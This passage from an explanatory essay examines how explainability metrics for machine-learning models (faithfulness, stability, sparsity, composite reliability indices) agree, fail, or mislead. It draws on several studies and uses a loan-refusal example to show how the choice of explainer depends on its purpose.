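Hedström and colleagues also used MetaQuantus to test whether metrics of the same property behave similarly. They correlated the metrics' results on the four checks and found more similarity within a property than between properties, although the correlations varied widely. This is limited evidence that the metrics agree, because two metrics could be equally resistant to noise and react equally to disruption, yet rank the explainers in opposite orders. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric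 may not be valid.

### Different questions or faulty metrics?

Shanklin and colleagues see most of the disagreement between faithfulness metrics as legitimate, because they think the metrics test different claims against the same standard, the model's actual behaviour. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness fit this description well, since the first measures whether features are enough and the second measures whether they are needed. But the argument is based on the metrics' formulas, so it shows only that two metrics define different quantities, not that both quantities are worth knowing or that a particular benchmark measured either accurately. They also leave open whether the choice of replacement value changes what a metric measures or only adds error.

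Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two explanations, and the easiest to collect is repeated runs of the same metric. If a metric's ranking changes with the random seed, its disagreement with other metrics is hard to interpret until the evaluator averages over many runs. Faithfulness correlation has this problem when it is computed on single images.

A model with known behaviour allows a stricter test. If each feature contributes to the output independently of the others, sufficiency and comprehensiveness must rank explanations in the same order when they use the same number of features and the same replacement values. Any difference in that case is a measurement error. The evaluator can then add an interaction of known size, such as two features that can substitute for each other, and predict which explanations should gain on one metric and lose on the other. If the scores change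 as predicted, the metrics are correctly measuring different things.

Training the model on inputs with missing parts, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar, would help explain why ROAD and deletion produce different rankings. If the rankings then converge, unnatural inputs caused the disagreement. If they still differ, the metrics probably measure different things, and the evaluator has to decide which one matters for the people who will use the explanation. Retraining changes the model, so this test is better suited to judging metrics than to auditing a system already in use.

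## Can one score stand for the overall reliability of an explanation?

No existing score can stand for the overall reliability of an explanation, though one would be useful to a bank comparing twenty explainers. Each score researchers have tested misses something important, and if several are averaged, changing the weights can change which explainer ranks first.

One score can stand for an explanation's overall reliability only if it tracks the other properties on the kind of model and data where people will use it. A correlation from a few graphs of borrowers and defendants doesn't establish that for a bank's tabular model. The score also has to keep tracking those properties once people choose and tune explainers to do well on it.

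### What selection does to a good metric

Imagine 36 explainers, one for each way that two dice can land. The first die gives the explainer's true faithfulness, from 1 to 6. The second gives how closely its technique resembles the metric's, for example because both replace a removed feature with the same value. The metric's score is the sum of the two dice. Over all 36 explainers, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with true faithfulness, so the metric looks useful.

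If the developers of the 18 least faithful explainers now copy the metric's technique, the second number for each of those explainers rises to 6. An explainer with a 2 and a 3 goes from a score of 5 to 8 and overtakes one with a 4 and a 3, although its faithfulness has not changed. The correlation between score and faithfulness across all 36 explainers falls to 0.41.

Selection can mislead even if nobody tunes anything. If the two dice stand for faithfulness and stability instead, with their total as the overall score, the two properties are unrelated by construction. But if a benchmark publishes only the six explainers with a total of 10 or more, faithfulness and stability have a correlation of −0.5 among them, because an explainer with a lower value on one needs a higher value on the other to reach 10. A reader could easily mistake this correlation for a trade-off.

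Something like the first problem appears in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. One of its explainers, Feature Ablation, replaces each feature with its average and records how much the prediction changes. One of its faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, works in nearly the same way. Another, Selectivity, removes features cumulatively, starting with the most important. These are average results for models that predicted well (an F1-score of 90% to 95%), on cases that every model got right:

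| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Feature Ablation leads by a wide margin on the first metric but barely leads on the second. LIME is the most stable of the three methods but the least faithful by Faithfulness Estimate, so stability would have been a poor proxy for faithfulness here.

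### Damaging explanations on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer tested metrics on pairs of explanations whose correct ranking they already knew. They wrote each explanation as a set of curves, one per feature, showing how much each value of that feature adds to the prediction. For the bank, the income curve might be −0.2 for a low income, 0 for a middle income and 0.2 for a high income.

They then damaged the curves in four ways. Three versions added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. The fourth shuffled the curve's values, so that a low income might add 0.2 and a high one nothing. They damaged the explanations rather than the data because noisier data would also have changed the correct explanation.

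The test used the same explainers, datasets and models as their correlations between metrics. The table gives the share of cases in which each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's fidelity score | 93% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
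| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 89% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 33% | 34% | 28% |

On average, the intact SHAP curves accounted for 80% of the variance in a model's predictions, while the shuffled curves predicted worse than a constant would have. Yet the shuffled curves usually scored better on the infidelity metric.

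Selbæk and Hammer argue that this happens because shuffling preserves the sizes of a curve's effects, and infidelity largely tests size. But equal sizes would explain a result near 50%, not 35%. The way they applied the metric may have contributed. They tested small changes, for which the ideal attribution is a slope, but these curves show contributions. For example, a low income contributes −0.2. Under infidelity, this counts as a prediction that a small raise would lower the score, when such a raise would increase it.

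If many forecasts are wrong in this way, smaller attributions get better scores. Noise makes attributions larger, whereas shuffling makes many of them smaller, because someone whose income falls halfway between a shuffled 0.2 and −0.2 gets an attribution of 0. The 35% may therefore reflect a mismatch between the metric and this type of explanation, and infidelity could work better for slopes.

Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated an attribution is, and noise tends to inflate one feature at the expense of the others. If income, savings and debt have 50%, 30% and 20% of the total attribution, noise might change those shares to 70%, 20% and 10%, which is more concentrated but less accurate. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so both may be working as intended, but a benchmark that includes them in a composite score can rate an explanation higher after noise has distorted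 it.

Max-sensitivity, a stability metric, detected damage about as well as the best faithfulness metrics, because both kinds of damage made the curves jagged and the explanations became unstable as well as wrong. Among the four undamaged explainers, max-sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with fidelity, so it couldn't be used to rank them. Its success at detecting this kind of damage therefore doesn't make stability a good proxy for faithfulness.

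The test also somewhat favours Selbæk and Hammer's own score, because it damages curves and their score uses curves. Even so, faithfulness correlation did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Such a test would still not check fairness. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found explanations that closely matched a model's decisions but made the model look much fairer than it was.

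### Scores and people

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations that score well are also the ones people find clear and useful. They compared eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in features treated as absent. The Zero baseline variant sets them to zero. Joint-Marginal draws each one separately from the whole dataset. Conditional draws them from cases similar to the one under review, and Filtered Conditional draws them from cases whose model scores fall in a chosen range.

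Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, together reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on payment fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's score, usually with an explanation from one of the variants, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. The screen looked the same for every variant.

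| Variant | Sparsity (average rank of 8) | Sensitivity (average rank of 8) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity (odds ratio) | Confidence (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Conditional | 2.15 | 6.77 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Joint-Marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

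A rank of 1 is best. Insertion is a faithfulness metric that here measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for confidence are relative to no explanation. If half of all explanations were rated "clear", an odds ratio of 0.68 would mean about 40% and one of 1.52 about 60%.

Filtered Conditional had the best sparsity and insertion scores of all eight variants, but reviewers found it confusing. Joint-Marginal, the clearest variant, tied for the worst insertion score. A new calculation across all eight variants gives a rank correlation of −0.67 between insertion and clarity, just short of the 0.74 needed for significance at the 5% level. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared metrics with ratings case by case. None of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser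 explanations were associated with lower confidence.

The sparsity result may be due to the screen, which showed only the top four features for every variant. Less sparse explanations therefore gave reviewers no more to read, although sparsity is usually justified as a way to reduce reading.

No variant detectably improved decision accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For Joint-Marginal, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly have fallen by a fifth or risen by three quarters. All eight variants had confidence estimates above 1, meaning an increase, but only four of the increases were larger than chance would readily explain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that greater confidence without greater accuracy can lead people to rely too much on a model.

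Most of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that got a similar result in an earlier experiment with analysts in 2021. Analysts were more accurate with the model's score and an explanation than with the score alone, but they were most accurate, and slowest, with only the transaction data. They liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case. That low variation would have improved LIME's score on a stability metric that compares different cases.

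### An index of explanation reliability

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* makes the most explicit attempt at a single number, the Explanation Reliability Index. It measures how far an explanation drifts under five kinds of change: small noise in the input, a duplicated feature, an update to the model, a shift in the data, and the passage of time in a sequence. Each average drift Δ becomes a score between 0 and 1:

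$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

A drift of 0 gives a perfect score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. An optional last step combines the scores using their mean, weighted mean, minimum or geometric mean.

The index has strengths as a summary of stability. Each component varies one thing at a time, so a low component score suggests a cause. The ranking of explainers hardly changed when the researchers switched between three measures of distance, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. They also advise reporting the lowest component alongside the mean.

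The index measures less than the word "reliability" suggests, because it has no component for faithfulness or fairness. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this and call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their results also cast doubt on whether it is necessary. They measured usefulness by how well a simple model could predict from the features that an explanation ranked highest. An explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input scored only 0.21 on stability over time, yet its features accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with none for the constant explanation, which scored 1.

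They also report that explainers with a high index were more useful on a Norwegian dataset of electricity demand. But on the drifts they publish for that dataset, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance both average 0.51, while their features accounted for 72% and 33% of the variance, respectively. The researchers' own explainer, MCIR, gets a perfect index by construction, so its score isn't evidence that the index works.

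The same dataset shows how much a composite depends on its weights. These scores are new calculations from the published drifts, for the four components reported there:

| Explainer | Noise | Duplicated feature | Model updates | Time | Mean, equal weights | Mean, time counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.53 | **0.55** | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
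| Random attributions | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.49 | **0.59** |

With equal weights, SHAP scores highest and random attributions score lowest. If stability over time gets double weight, random attributions score highest. That weighting is plausible, because the paper suggests giving time more weight for data of this kind. The paper doesn't explain why random attributions are so stable over time, an oddity that is easy to spot in the separate columns but not in a composite score. Using the minimum instead of the mean puts random attributions last, at 0.14.

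### Merging explanations instead of ranking them

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) use a single number for a different purpose, to weight explainers. They score the explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which finds a rule that is enough to fix the prediction) on complexity, stability and faithfulness. They then use TOPSIS, a standard decision method, to turn each explainer's three scores into one weight. An explainer gets more weight the closer its scores are to those of a hypothetical explainer that is best on all three criteria, and the further they are from those of one that is worst on all three.

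The weights decide how much each explainer counts in a merged ranking of the features. A feature earns 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, multiplied by the explainer's weight. Here is an invented example for a loan applicant:

| Explainer | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | Income | Savings | Debt |
| Anchor | 0.3 | Savings | Debt | Income |
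| LIME | 0.2 | Savings | Income | Debt |

Savings gets 0.63 points, income 0.58 and debt 0.15. The merged explanation ranks savings first, although SHAP, the method with the largest weight, ranks income first.

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the merged explanation never to be the worst on any metric. On German credit data, over ten applicants, it succeeded:

| Explainer | Complexity (average rank of 4) | Stability (average rank of 4) | Faithfulness (average rank of 4) |
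|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

On another credit dataset, PAKDD2010, the merged explanation using TOPSIS tied for the worst faithfulness, and the one using EDAS, a similar method, was the worst outright. Averages over ten cases are also very noisy. The approach suits someone who wants a compromise and has no reason to favour one explainer, but the compromise depends on the weights given to the criteria. Chatterjee and colleagues weighted the three criteria equally because they had no basis for anything else, and they say other weights need study.

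A merged ranking is also harder to interpret. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, while Anchor looks for conditions that keep the prediction the same. A ranking that combines their results may not represent either one correctly.

### Minimum standards and undominated explainers

Minimum thresholds prevent a very good score on one property from making up for a terrible score on another. A bank could require an explainer to beat random explanations of the same type and size on faithfulness, to give the same main reasons when run twice, and to reach a set level of faithfulness for the worst-served group. Explainers could fail the first requirement, since random edges often scored best on faithfulness in the graph study. Because metrics of the same property can disagree, the bank should set thresholds on at least two faithfulness metrics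 that use different techniques.

Thresholds need justification too. With a limit of 80%, scores of 79.9% and 80.1% get opposite results, and developers can tune an explainer to just pass. Some requirements are also impossible to meet together. If a model's output jumps, for instance, no attribution that accounts for the whole output can also satisfy a fixed limit on how fast explanations change.

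A second approach avoids weights and thresholds. One explainer *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Evaluators can drop the dominated explainers and report the rest with all their scores. In the German credit table, the merged explanation dominates Anchor and LIME, so only it and SHAP remain. No weights on those three columns could make Anchor or LIME the best choice, as long as better ranks count for more. But Anchor is only 0.1 behind the merged explanation on complexity, so with a few more applicants it might no longer be dominated.

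The result also depends on which properties the evaluator includes. When applied to the eight Shapley variants' average scores on sparsity, sensitivity, insertion and deletion (the reverse of insertion), this rule eliminates three variants because the Zero baseline dominates them. These are the search-based counterfactual variant, the variant that replaces absent features with their mean, and Conditional. Yet all three had above-average clarity estimates, while the Zero baseline had the worst. The rule also keeps the three variants that reviewers found significantly confusing.

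Adding clarity as a fifth property would restore the three eliminated variants, which raised confidence most without a detectable gain in accuracy, so all eight would remain. The more properties an evaluator includes, the fewer explainers this rule can eliminate, so it usually produces a shortlist and leaves the final choice to someone who knows what the explanation is for.

### Debugging a model and explaining a refusal

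Suppose a bank has three explainers and three tests. The first trains models with a deliberate error, such as a reliance on the application's reference number, and counts how often the explainer exposes it. The second runs the explainer twice on the same applicants and counts how often the main reasons stay the same. The third checks the reasons against models whose workings the bank knows, and reports the share of correct reasons for the worst-served group. The results are invented:

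| Explainer | Exposes a planted error | Same reasons when rerun | Correct reasons, worst-served group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 62% | 83% | 81% |
| B | 78% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| C | 90% | 100% | 74% | 88% |

C has the highest average, and none of the three dominates another.

An engineer debugging the model should choose A. Faithfulness matters most here because an error the explanation misses may reach customers. A's reasons often change between runs, but the engineer can run it fifty times and average the results. Changes that come from the model, such as those at a sharp income threshold, are useful, and smoothing would hide them. Readability matters less, since the engineer can study all the features and rerun the model to check a suspicion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise recommend proxy metrics for debugging and advise against using them to judge whether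 people will understand or trust an explanation.

For letters to refused applicants, the bank might require at least 95% on the second test and 85% on the third. Only B passes both. An applicant gets one letter and can't average fifty versions of it, so the same application should produce the same reasons each time. The applicant also can't check the reasons against the model, so they must be highly accurate for every group. C is perfectly consistent, but it would give the wrong reasons to a quarter of applicants in the worst-served group, and rerunning it would produce the same errors.

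The bank also needs to test the model itself for discrimination. Regulations justify these notices partly as a way to prevent discrimination (*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, 2022), but explainers don't reliably show whether a model is fair.

Finally, the bank should test the letters on applicants, because their position is very different from that of fraud reviewers with a screen full of data. It could ask applicants what they would correct or change after reading the letter, then run the model with those changes. If the model's score doesn't change as they expected from the letter, the explanation has failed for this purpose, however well it does on faithfulness and stability.
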